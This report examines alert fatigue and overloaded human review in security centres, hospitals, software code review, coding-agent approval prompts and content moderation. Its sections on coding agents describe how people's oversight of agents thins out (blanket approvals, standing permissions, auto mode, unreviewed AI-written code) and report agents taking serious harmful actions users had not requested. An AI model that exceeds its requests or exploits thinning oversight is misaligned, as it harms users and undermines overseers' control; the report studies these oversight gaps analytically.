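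Security teams can also rank alerts instead of removing them. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that scores each alert by features such as how rare it is and how many different rules the same computer has recently triggered. Analysts then start at the top and stop when their time runs out. Across eight data sets, this method ranked a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for ranking by the severity level assigned to each alert. The experiment did not test analysts, so it doesn't show whether people read a better list more attentively.

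### When AI reads the alerts first

A 2025 survey by Tariq and colleagues, *Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres*, distinguishes AI that acts alone, AI that supports an analyst who decides, and collaboration in which the AI and the analyst adapt to each other. Ndichu and colleagues applied this scheme to 87 studies and found many of the first two kinds and hardly any of the third. Few of the studies tested a system in a working security centre.

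A model that is highly accurate on a balanced test can still leave people with too much to read. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 real threats and correctly dismissed 46 of 50 false alarms. If it did equally well on 100,000 alerts, of which 10 were linked to real attacks, it would pass on all 10, along with about 8,000 false alarms. A newer model that wrongly passed on only 1% of harmless alerts would still send analysts about 100 false alarms for every alert linked to a real attack.

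In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied what analysts do with an AI agent's conclusions. Two of the researchers worked in a university's security centre for 14 months and built an agent that gathered evidence on each alert and drafted a report. Six experienced analysts then used it on 108 alerts. They reused at least part of its text in 91% of cases but kept its verdict in only 67%, so they were not approving its reports automatically.

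Nearly all their corrections treated alerts as less serious than the agent had. They deleted the agent's recommended action in 34 cases and never added one. They also closed as harmless 26 of the 40 alerts that the agent had called uncertain. Fifteen of those 26 came from a single rule about a tool for making a computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students on that network often used the tool, but the agent didn't. Many of the corrections may well have been right, but nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts. The study therefore shows people removing suspected false alarms, but provides little evidence about whether they would notice an attack that the agent had missed.

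Practitioners worry about that second kind of error. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 security-centre workers who had used language models. The interviewees rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, mainly because it could let an attack through. One manager described how people skip a review once because the model has been working well, "and then they skip it again and again".

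### Adding alerts after a miss

The closest match to windup would be an institution that responds to a serious miss by adding alerts when its staff already can't read the ones they have. The new alerts would make further misses more likely, which would lead to more alerts.

Security teams are under pressure to raise too many alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees said that firms monitoring other companies' networks report almost anything suspicious, because they fear being fined or looking incompetent if they miss something. Their customers then have to read the extra alarms. Similarly, most of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. That is sensible if people have time to check, but otherwise it adds to the overload that Thurner and colleagues list among the causes of over-reliance.

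In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, the hospital committees responsible for alerts knew that doctors already had too many, and they were reluctant to add more. But they rarely changed or retired old ones. They counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed, whether or not doctors accepted it or patients benefited.

The committees limit which alerts are added but have almost no way to remove them, because they did not treat a useless interruption as an error. In control terms, this is more like a ratchet than windup, because overcorrection from windup eventually ends, while an alert stays until someone removes it, however brief the problem that prompted it.

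Some institutions respond to overload by cutting alerts, at the risk of missing something. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, describes hospitals that disabled alarms because earlier experience had shown that nurses couldn't cope with them. This is the opposite of windup, because the demand for correction falls when staff reach their limit.

None of these studies counts an institution's alerts before and after a serious miss, so they can't establish how common the full cycle is. Researchers making that count would also have to judge whether the new alerts were useful. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026), one new alert about sinus infections raised the share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment from 7% to 30%. Doctors typically spent seven seconds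 on it. Adding an alert can evidently work even where doctors already see many, although the study didn't measure whether they paid less attention to the others.

### What carries over to approving agents' actions

A drug alert works much like an approval gate, interrupting an action before it happens and letting it proceed with one click. But the doctor chose the prescription, usually after examining the patient, so one person has thought about it even if the doctor dismisses the alert unread. When a developer approves a prompt unread, the agent chose the command and the developer may not have followed the steps that led to it, so possibly nobody has thought about the command.

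Doctors can prescribe safely without an alert, and security analysts can search the logs themselves, but someone approving an agent's action may have only the approval prompt to go on. This makes a high approval rate harder to defend than a high rate of overridden alerts, although developers who know their project well can sometimes judge an action without relying on the prompt.

Ancker and colleagues' finding about repeated alerts probably carries over to AI agents, and it suggests that an organisation should look first at prompts that people have already answered. But a repeated drug alert usually concerns the same drug and patient, whereas a repeated command can do something new. If an agent has edited a script since the developer last allowed it to run, the prompt may look identical, but the earlier approval is no longer a good reason to approve it again.

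Banstola and colleagues' experience suggests giving approvers evidence from the original source along with the prompt. In the first four weeks, analysts brought only three alerts to the agent because they didn't trust its written account of its findings. The researchers then had the software attach screenshots of the original sources, which the language model could not have made up, and analysts used the agent on 105 alerts over the next two months. An approval prompt could similarly show the files a command would change, taken from the system rather than the agent's description.

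## What records from software development show

Software companies record who reviewed each code change and how long the review took, so researchers can use these records to track a whole group of reviewers through months of rising load. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied such records from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

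In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged into the product each month within a year. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Few companies promote AI use this strongly, so reviewers elsewhere may have come under less pressure.

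### Three times the changes, 1.5 times the reviewers

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

The falling percentages hide how much reviewing people still did, because they apply to a total three times as large. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the figures work out roughly as follows:

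| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. Reviewers commented on two-thirds more pull requests than before, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each one commented on only about a tenth more. He et al. find a similar pattern for the median reviewer, who commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

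The number of reviews with comments stayed flat while the load doubled, probably because reviewers had reached the limit of the time they were willing to give to other people's code. Each could have done more than three such reviews a month, but they also had their own code to write, and the company's target counted only merged pull requests.

A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read it. The automated reviewer may already have raised the obvious points, or the change may have been fine. Changes seem to have received less human review as the volume of code grew, whether or not AI wrote them. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments.

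### Why the delays shrank

He and colleagues also measured the time from a developer's first saved piece of code to the merge. The time that one pull request in ten exceeded rose through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026, which suggests that the team fell behind and then caught up.

For pull requests on which a person had commented, however, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The share of merged pull requests that went through this slow route fell from a peak of about 48% before the target to 21%. Late in the period, the company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

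The average delay can fall without any review getting faster if a larger share of changes takes the quicker route. Suppose half of all changes take three days and the other half take one, for an average of two days. If only a fifth take three days and the rest take one, the average falls to 1.4 days.

The company first let pull requests wait for review. Later it let more of them pass with little or no human reading, which made the overload harder to see.

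The remaining difference between 73 and 63 hours is weaker evidence that reviewers had become slower, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines over the period and reviewers may increasingly have saved their comments for the hardest changes. But size doesn't explain all of the delay, since AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author, with no more rounds of revision.

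### What reverts and repairs can reveal

Unread changes do harm only if they contain faults, so He and colleagues checked for problems after merging by counting reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests at the end of the period than at the start. The number of reverts per developer rose, but by less than the number of pull requests (1.4 times compared with 1.8 times, by their estimate of the effect of AI use).

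Their second test looked for signs that developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it, and found no clear sign that they did. In the seven days after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the store that holds a project's code) than after another pull request was merged. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request with a new feature. People who had just merged AI-written code were busier in general, and the remaining difference of half a point or less is well within chance.

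He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but the results don't rule out a gradual build-up of hidden faults. A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, and people who read less code will probably notice fewer problems or notice them later. The test of repairs covers only fixes by the same author within two weeks, so it misses a fault that a colleague repairs or a customer finds months later. The study also had no records of outages or reported bugs.

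Less reassuringly, the number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 2.1 times for new features and 1.8 times for pull requests overall. Developers may have used AI to fix old bugs they had never had time for, or they may have been fixing new ones. The company's issue tracker could have shown which, but He and colleagues didn't have access to it.

### Review rates in public AI projects

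Public code repositories offer a way to check whether this company is typical. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined 1,278 repositories from prominent AI developers and 857 AI-related repositories from other organisations. They compared early 2024, before coding agents left any trace in the data, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the end of the second period, they could identify AI use in 17% of pull requests, which is a minimum because many tools leave no trace.

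About 80% of merged pull requests without detected AI use had a human review, roughly the same as in early 2024. For those with detected AI use, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. In June 2026, for example, the rates were 79% without detected AI use and 71% with it when every pull request counted equally, but both were 78% when weighted by contributors.

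The gap therefore seems to come from repositories with many AI-written changes per contributor, while a typical contributor works on a project that reviews AI-written and human-written changes about equally often. Weighting by contributor is better for learning what reviewers normally do. But counting every pull request equally is better for estimating how much code nobody has checked, because a project that merges a thousand unread changes adds more unread code than one that merges ten.

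A few very productive accounts produce a large share of the pull requests merged without human review. Bodkin and colleagues identify 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter and call them "fleet operators", assuming that such accounts rely on automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but only about 20% in June 2026. Calculated from the published monthly figures, their share that month was about 15% of all merged pull requests, but 39% of those without a human review.

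Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume alone and did not check whether they used agents, so the decline does not show that people who run many agents escape review. Much of the decline also comes from changes in which repositories were active. In the 332 repositories active throughout, the review rate for these accounts was 44% in June 2026, close to its level two years earlier.

Across all accounts, the share of merged pull requests that humans reviewed fell from about 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026, the same level as at He and colleagues' company. Merged pull requests per month roughly tripled over that time, partly because more repositories were active, so the number without human review roughly quadrupled.

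Bodkin and colleagues also found that reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code. Among human-reviewed pull requests, comments per thousand lines fell from about 4.0 to 1.8 in those without detected AI use, and to 1.4 in those with it. Most of this decline occurred because pull requests got larger. Without detected AI use, the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell only from about 1.5 to 1.1. The extra lines may have received less attention, but some of them will have been in generated files, which reviewers don't normally read.

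By contrast, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues' *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), also a study of public code, found that human review became more common. The share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual rate for human-written ones. Projects that at first merged agents' work unchecked evidently began to review it like any other code.

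Agarwal and colleagues warn that such trends can reverse under a different but equally reasonable definition. For 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who looked at the result was the developer who had started the agent. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

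### What reviewers changed

Pull request records can't show whether reviewers felt overloaded or what they did about it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. Among those who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 56% found it harder than before to keep up with the volume of reviews, and 22% found it easier. Asked how often they review less thoroughly than they want to, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often.

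These answers suggest that many reviewers still hold their old standard and know they are falling short of it, since people whose standards had slipped completely would presumably report no shortfall. Bartolucci and Vivo's simulated reviewer, by contrast, checks less when the queue is long, which the simulation treats as the best use of the time. However, only about 9% of the developers Newman and colleagues invited took part, and those who find reviewing frustrating may have been more likely to respond.

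Reviewers responded mainly by choosing what to read. In the survey, 57% had become more selective about which parts of a pull request they looked at, and 41% more often decided at the outset whether to review a change in depth, wait or skip it. Only 34% had set aside more time for reviewing. Most (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards broader questions, such as how a change is designed and whether it solves the right problem.

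Deciding which code needs close review has also become harder. One interviewee used to read a reliable colleague's code less closely, but can no longer tell how much of it the colleague has thought about, and now reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's. In the survey, 49% of respondents said that authors are now more often unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said this happens less often.

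AI review tools haven't ended the overload. 82% of respondents had used AI to help them review, and most of them thought it made their reviews faster and better. Yet people who used AI reported slightly more difficulty handling the volume than those who hadn't. This is weak evidence against the tools, because people with too much to review have the most reason to try them.

Developers gave the highest ratings to measures that reduce the work each review takes. Of those who had seen authors explain the purpose of a change, about seven in ten ranked this among the two most helpful measures. The share was about two-thirds for having authors check their own work before submitting it, but only about a third for assigning more people or hours to review. These ratings are opinions, and Newman and colleagues didn't test whether any of the measures helps reviewers find more faults.

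### Surrender or a change of method

People who work directly with coding agents have also become selective about what they check. In the usage logs that Anthropic published with its announcement of auto mode, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

The contrast resembles the shift that Newman and colleagues describe, in which people's attention moves from the details to the general direction of the work. But it doesn't prove that users judge commands as carefully as plans. Most commands are routine, and a user who rejects a plan is often just asking for a different approach.

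A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. As of June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic notes that many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

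These records could mean that people have tired of checking and now approve whatever the agent does. They could also mean that people have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

Anthropic found earlier that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This supports the view that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience, because people who had given up on oversight would have little reason to interrupt more.

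But not every interruption is an act of oversight, since someone who interrupts because the agent is slow may never notice a dangerous command. In the same study, users supplied missing technical information or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Part of the rise in automatic approval may also have little to do with trust. Anthropic points out that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have wanted the agent to act more independently from the start but taken time to change the setting. The study's most experienced users, with 750 sessions in a few months, are probably unusual and may have worked differently from others since their first day.

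The best evidence for surrender comes from reviewers of public code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, 11,429 reviews in total. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments per review fell by 22%, from 1.01 in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

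Better code from the agents could produce the same pattern. Yu and colleagues have no direct measure of code quality, but they looked at human-written pull requests in the same repositories. Reviewers approved 38% of these in January 2025 and 29% in June, while approvals of agent-written code rose, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient towards everyone. They may have grown careless about agents' code, or they may have had good reason to trust it more.

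The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it can rise even if reviewers become less careful. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers had growing backlogs and spent less time on each change once they opened it. Reviewers could also have caused the same delay by deciding that agents' work could wait.

A follow-up study of the same reviewers weakens the case that they had surrendered their judgment. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, confirmed that approvals rise gradually with experience, but found that the reviewers' comments didn't get shorter or become less varied, technical or practical. The reviewers wrote fewer comments, but by these measures each one was as good as before. If they had stopped reviewing carefully, their comments would probably have become vaguer as well.

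The records suggest that people have changed how they oversee agents. They still judge plans, designs and some of the results, but these don't always reveal a harmful command that the agent ran along the way. How much protection people lose when they stop looking at individual commands depends on how much they caught before. In Anthropic's trial, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so users who replace the approval prompts with a good automated check may lose very little, though users who just switch the prompts off lose whatever protection they had.

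Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the trial, but it covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more often in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage.

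### The four signs of windup

The software records mostly show demand for human review falling as reviewers reached their limit, whereas in a saturated controller the demand for correction keeps growing. The company in He and colleagues' study asked for less human review as the load rose, and eventually approved some changes automatically. Agent users also wrote standing rules, but these granted permissions. Such rules accumulate as a controller's stored term does, except that each one reduces the amount of checking.

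This may be partly because the company measured merged pull requests. The problem managers saw was therefore too little output, which human review made harder to fix. A company that tracked the faults reviewers missed as closely as output might have tightened its reviews instead.

Some demands did grow. Automated review spread to most of the company's pull requests, adding a new source of correction without requiring more work from the people already at their limit. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers had used or seen an expectation that authors check their own work before submitting it. This adds work for authors and should leave reviewers with less to do.

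Some reviewers told Newman and colleagues that they fall short of their own standards. They want to correct more than they can, which comes closest to a stored demand. But the survey provides no evidence that this wish grows with each missed review, or that these reviewers would check too much once they had the time.

None of these records shows overcorrection. That alone is only weak evidence against windup, because the second and third signs can appear only after an overload ends. The data from He and colleagues stop in April 2026, with the company's output at about its highest level, and the number of merged pull requests in Bodkin and colleagues' repositories was still rising in the last quarter, so even a wound-up controller would not have overshot yet. The lack of growth in demand is stronger evidence against windup, because that growth should appear during the overload.

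None of these studies compares organisations as the fourth sign requires. The records also don't cover the projects that stopped accepting submissions altogether, a far stronger reaction than anything at the company in He and colleagues' study.

Uninspected work accumulated instead. At that company, about one in three pull requests is now merged into the product without human review, and nobody has counted the faults in them. Reviewers with more time could clear a queue of waiting changes, but merged changes no longer appear in any queue, so someone would have to decide to go back and read them.

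## What content moderation shows when reviewers suddenly become scarce

In March 2020, the largest social media platforms responded to the pandemic by sending home many of the content moderators who decide whether posts break the rules. The platforms lost much of their reviewing capacity within weeks, whereas reviewers at the software companies became overloaded over months as the amount of code grew. The platforms also published figures on what they removed before, during and after the shortage.

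Platforms normally combine software with human judgment. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes how software flags potentially harmful videos and sends them to reviewers, who decide whether to remove them. The reviewers' decisions also help train the software. Every quarter, reviewers clear millions of flagged videos. If YouTube removes a video, its owner can appeal. Tubefilter, an online video news site, reports that YouTube has said it employs roughly 10,000 reviewers.

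The shortage is a natural experiment, an event that changes one condition for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Moderators went home because of a virus, not because they had performed badly or harmful posts had become more common. But the effect of the shortage is hard to isolate, because lockdowns probably changed what people posted and the platforms were improving their detection software at the same time. The platforms also said their review capacity had fallen, but not by how much.

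### YouTube chose to remove too much

When YouTube had fewer reviewers, it let software remove videos that nobody had reviewed, knowing that some would be harmless. It could instead have limited enforcement to what the remaining staff could check, which would have kept its decisions accurate but left more harmful videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted even lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

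The table compares the quarters before and during the shortage with one from 2022, two years after reviewers began to return. The appeal counts for 2020 are from MyJoyOnline (2020), the number of videos restored during the shortage is from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the 2022 figures are from Google (2022).

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2022 |
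|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 271,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 11% |
| Videos restored on appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 | 29,000 |
| Restored per 1,000 removed | 7 | 14 | 5 |

The doubling of appeals is weak evidence about accuracy, because removals nearly doubled too. Owners appealed 2.7% of removals before the shortage and 2.9% during it. The share of appeals that succeeded, which is better evidence, doubled, so the number of videos restored per 1,000 removals also doubled.

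The true error rate is at least 14 in 1,000, but it could be higher because the owners of about 97% of the removed videos never appealed. Many may not have cared enough to object, since three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer. Fifty percent is almost certainly too high an estimate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

YouTube also gave channel owners less reason to appeal. It normally issues a strike, a formal penalty against the channel, when it removes a video. During the shortage, it withheld strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. This reduced the harm to owners from mistaken removals, but it probably also hid some of the mistakes, because owners who faced no penalty could ignore the removal. In 2022, owners appealed 4.8% of removals, even though far fewer of their appeals succeeded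 than during the shortage. The comparison with 2022 needs some caution, however, because YouTube changed how it counts appeals in June 2020.

YouTube expected more appeals and assigned extra staff to them. This was probably a good use of scarce reviewers, because half of the appeals they read concerned a mistaken removal, and checking removed videos at random would probably have found far fewer. Mistakes were also common enough among appeals that reviewers' tendency to miss rare targets should have mattered little. But an appeal comes only after the video is down, and it can reveal only wrongful removals, since the owner of a harmful video that the software missed has no reason to complain.

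The extra removals had little visible effect on what people watched. YouTube samples videos to estimate its violative view rate, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. According to BusinessWorld's *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time*, this rate was steady over the six quarters to the end of 2020. Removing millions of videos that almost nobody had seen could hardly have lowered it, but it might have risen if YouTube had removed less.

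### Facebook and Instagram lost their appeals

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, also relied more on software, but its removals rose in some categories and fell in others. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020), by the company's head of integrity, reports that removals of hate speech on Facebook rose from 9.6 to 22.5 million between the first and second quarters, and removals of terrorist content rose from 6.3 to 8.7 million. Removals of posts about suicide and self-injury fell on both Facebook and Instagram. On Instagram, removals of child nudity and sexual exploitation fell by about half.

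The company relied heavily on people to judge posts in the categories where removals fell. Reviewers also helped improve the software that finds exact or near copies of posts they had already judged harmful, so losing one reviewer could mean many fewer automatic removals. The company had just extended its automatic detection of hate speech to more languages, so hate speech removals could grow even as the number of reviewers shrank.

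Unlike YouTube, the company largely stopped taking appeals. EFF, a digital rights group, found that Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter. In the first quarter, Instagram had removed about a million posts for child nudity or exploitation and restored 16,200 of them after appeals. In the second quarter, it removed about half a million and restored ten. If its software and reviewers were wrong as often as before, nearly 8,000 posts stayed down that Instagram would previously have restored.

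A company can find some of its mistakes without appeals. Facebook restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content in the second quarter, none of them in response to an appeal. That was about 6% of such removals, up from 3% in the quarter before, possibly because a single faulty rule can remove thousands of similar posts, which the company can restore together once it finds the error. Instagram restored only 70 of more than 380,000 posts in the same category.

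Facebook also stopped estimating how often people saw violent content or nudity, because it gave priority to removing harmful posts. The shortage therefore reduced measurement as well as correction. YouTube's appeals showed that its accuracy was falling, but Instagram had no appeals, so its record of successful complaints would have been the same if it had made no mistakes.

### What happened when the reviewers came back

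YouTube was bringing more reviewers back by September 2020. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, said the record number of removals happened because the company chose to err on the side of protecting users while machines "couldn't be as precise as humans".

YouTube's excess removals don't fit windup, because they came during the shortage, whereas a wound-up controller overshoots after its capacity returns. They were also deliberate, and they had a different mechanism. They appeared at once because YouTube switched to a second means of removing videos, which had plenty of capacity but was less accurate.

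By 2022, removals were below their pre-pandemic level and appeals succeeded less often. The excess had therefore ended by then, but these figures don't show how quickly. Even a slow return to normal would be weak evidence of windup, because the company had to rehire or reconnect its reviewers while the pandemic continued.

Facebook provides a better test because some of its removals depended heavily on people. Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) shows a partial recovery, and later reports track it into 2021. The figures are in millions of posts. The earliest ones for suicide and self-injury come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020).

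| Quarter | Facebook, suicide and self-injury | Instagram, suicide and self-injury | Facebook, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2019 | 5.0 | – | – |
| Q1 2020 | 1.7 | – | 9.6 |
| Q2 2020 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 22.5 |
| Q3 2020 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 22.1 |
| Q4 2020 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 26.9 |
| Q1 2021 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 25.2 |
| Q2 2021 | 16.8 | 3.0 | 31.5 |

Facebook's removals of suicide and self-injury posts returned to their late 2019 level after about a year and then more than tripled. This looks at first like a textbook overshoot. If 5 million removals per quarter is normal, Facebook made 13.6 million fewer than normal over the four quarters of 2020 and 11.8 million more than normal in the second quarter of 2021. Those two figures are close, and in the earlier worked example of windup the overshoot equalled the shortfall.

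But Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021*, attributes the jump to a technical fix that let the company go back and remove harmful posts it had missed. Those posts were still up, so removing them was like clearing a queue. The arithmetic may also work out neatly by chance. Most of the drop from 5 million came in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work until March, so something besides the shortage probably contributed, and 5 million may not have been the normal level.

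Software companies could search their unreviewed code the same way if they had a tool that recognised the faults. But a late search can't undo the harm done in the meantime. For example, people have already seen an old post by the time it is taken down.

Instagram's figures come closer to showing an overshoot linked to reviewers. Its removals in this category reached 3.4 million at the end of 2020, which Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020*, attributes to increased reviewer capacity. They fell by about a quarter in the next three months. Reviewers may have been catching up on old posts, or people may have posted more harmful material that winter. Overcorrection would mean that an unusually large share of the extra removals were harmless posts, and the reports don't give that share.

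Hate speech removals stayed high after reviewers returned, while hate speech fell from about 10 or 11 in every 10,000 views of Facebook content in the third quarter of 2020 to 5 in every 10,000 in the second quarter of 2021. Removals were growing as hate speech became rarer, which looks like overcorrection, but hate speech might have become more common again if Facebook had removed less. The company credits the decline mainly to changes in how it ranks posts, so it's hard to say how much the removals contributed.

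Facebook reduced automatic removals in another category, drug-related posts, to improve accuracy. In the press call for its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q1 2021* (2021), the company said that adjusting its automation had caused a temporary drop in removals. Facebook could evidently cut back automatic removals when it noticed too many errors, but it is less clear whether it noticed them in every category, given how much its appeals had shrunk.

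### Temporary limits on review that lasted for years

One measure from 2020 that reduced human review outlasted the shortage. Meta introduced rules that automatically closed some review jobs so that fewer reports reached its moderators, while reports it considered high-risk stayed open. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, came across these rules in a case about a post denying the Holocaust.

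Users had reported the post six times without getting it removed. In two of those cases, human reviewers wrongly decided that it broke no rules. One user reported it in May 2023 and appealed when Meta left it up, but Meta automatically closed the appeal under pandemic rules that were still in force more than three years after moderators had gone home.

The Board asked Meta to state publicly whether it had ended all of these rules, and Meta's *Holocaust Denial Post* lists the request as one that Meta is implementing in full. Like the standing permissions that users of coding agents write, the rules reduced the demand for review and stayed in force after the situation that prompted them had passed.

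Users still wanted their cases heard. The Oversight Board received more than a million appeals between October 2020, when it began accepting them, and the end of 2021. It counted about 114,000 in the last quarter of 2020, 203,000 in the next and 207,000 in the one after. To pass a million, it must have averaged about 238,000 a quarter for the rest of 2021. The Board's first annual report describes "enormous pent-up demand" for independent appeals, but if people had mainly been submitting old grievances, appeals would have started high and then declined. The increase looks more like steady demand for a new service that people were still discovering.

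By the end of June 2021, the Board had decided 11 cases, about one for every 48,000 appeals. Because it could never read every appeal, it has to choose cases that can change Meta's rules for everyone.

### Why removal delays don't measure a backlog

Removal counts measure how much work a platform finished, but not how much was waiting. The EU's Digital Services Act later created a far more detailed record. Since September 2023, the largest platforms have had to send the European Commission a "statement of reasons" each time they restrict a post or an account in the EU. The statements go into a public database and include the dates of both the content and the decision.

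Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analysed 131 million statements submitted over ten days in November 2023. The mean time between the posting of content and the platform's decision to restrict it was 457.9 days for content posted before the database opened on 25 September and 3.9 days for content posted afterwards. Kaushal and colleagues call this a significant speeding up and suggest that platforms may have improved their processes or prepared for the new law.

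Most of the gap arises because a post's date limits how long the decision to restrict it could have taken. Of the posts a platform restricts on 20 November, for example, those from before the database opened on 25 September are all more than eight weeks old, and the rest are at most eight weeks old. The comparison for that day is therefore between slow decisions on older posts and quicker decisions on newer ones.

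The two means would differ greatly even if nothing had changed. Imagine a platform that always removes nine in ten harmful posts after two days and the tenth after 400 days. In November, all the removed posts from after the opening would have taken two days to remove, and all those from before it would have taken 400 days. The platform's true mean would still be about 42 days. To find a real change, researchers would have to follow posts from different months for equally long and compare, for example, the share removed within 30 days.

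The same problem affects delays measured in the data selected for *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023). *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* excludes content published before 25 August 2023, when the law began to apply to the largest platforms. That was reasonable for studying what platforms restrict and why, but it removes every long delay from the paper's two months of statements.

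In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analysed all 353 million statements from eight social media platforms over the database's first 100 days, including those about old content. TikTok made 89% of its decisions on the day the content appeared. Facebook made 72% within a week and 21.5% after more than 30 days. YouTube and Pinterest made about 71% of theirs after more than 30 days.

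These differences may have little to do with how busy reviewers were. The database uses a single field for the date of a post and the date someone opened an account, and 57% of Facebook's decisions concerned accounts. If Facebook suspended a ten-year-old account today, the record could show a ten-year delay. Most of YouTube's statements concerned advertisements and other content outside the standard types. X reported that it acted on every item the day it was created, without any automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider very implausible.

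Even accurate dates would not reveal the backlog. The delay includes the time before anyone noticed the post, and the record doesn't show when a user or program first flagged it. The database also omits posts that reviewers examined and left up, as well as those still waiting for review. If a platform handled new reports first and let old ones pile up, its average delay would fall while its queue grew.

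The database does show delays in reporting. TikTok at first submitted its statements on the day of each decision, but in the second half of the 100 days the average delay rose to as much as eight days. The decisions themselves may have been as quick as before. YouTube's record contains sudden surges, such as 732,400 decisions on 5 October, compared with 112,800 on a typical day. Nearly all of these decisions disabled advertisements, supposedly without automation, but Trujillo and colleagues doubt that people made so many in a day. The surges therefore probably don't show reviewers clearing a backlog.

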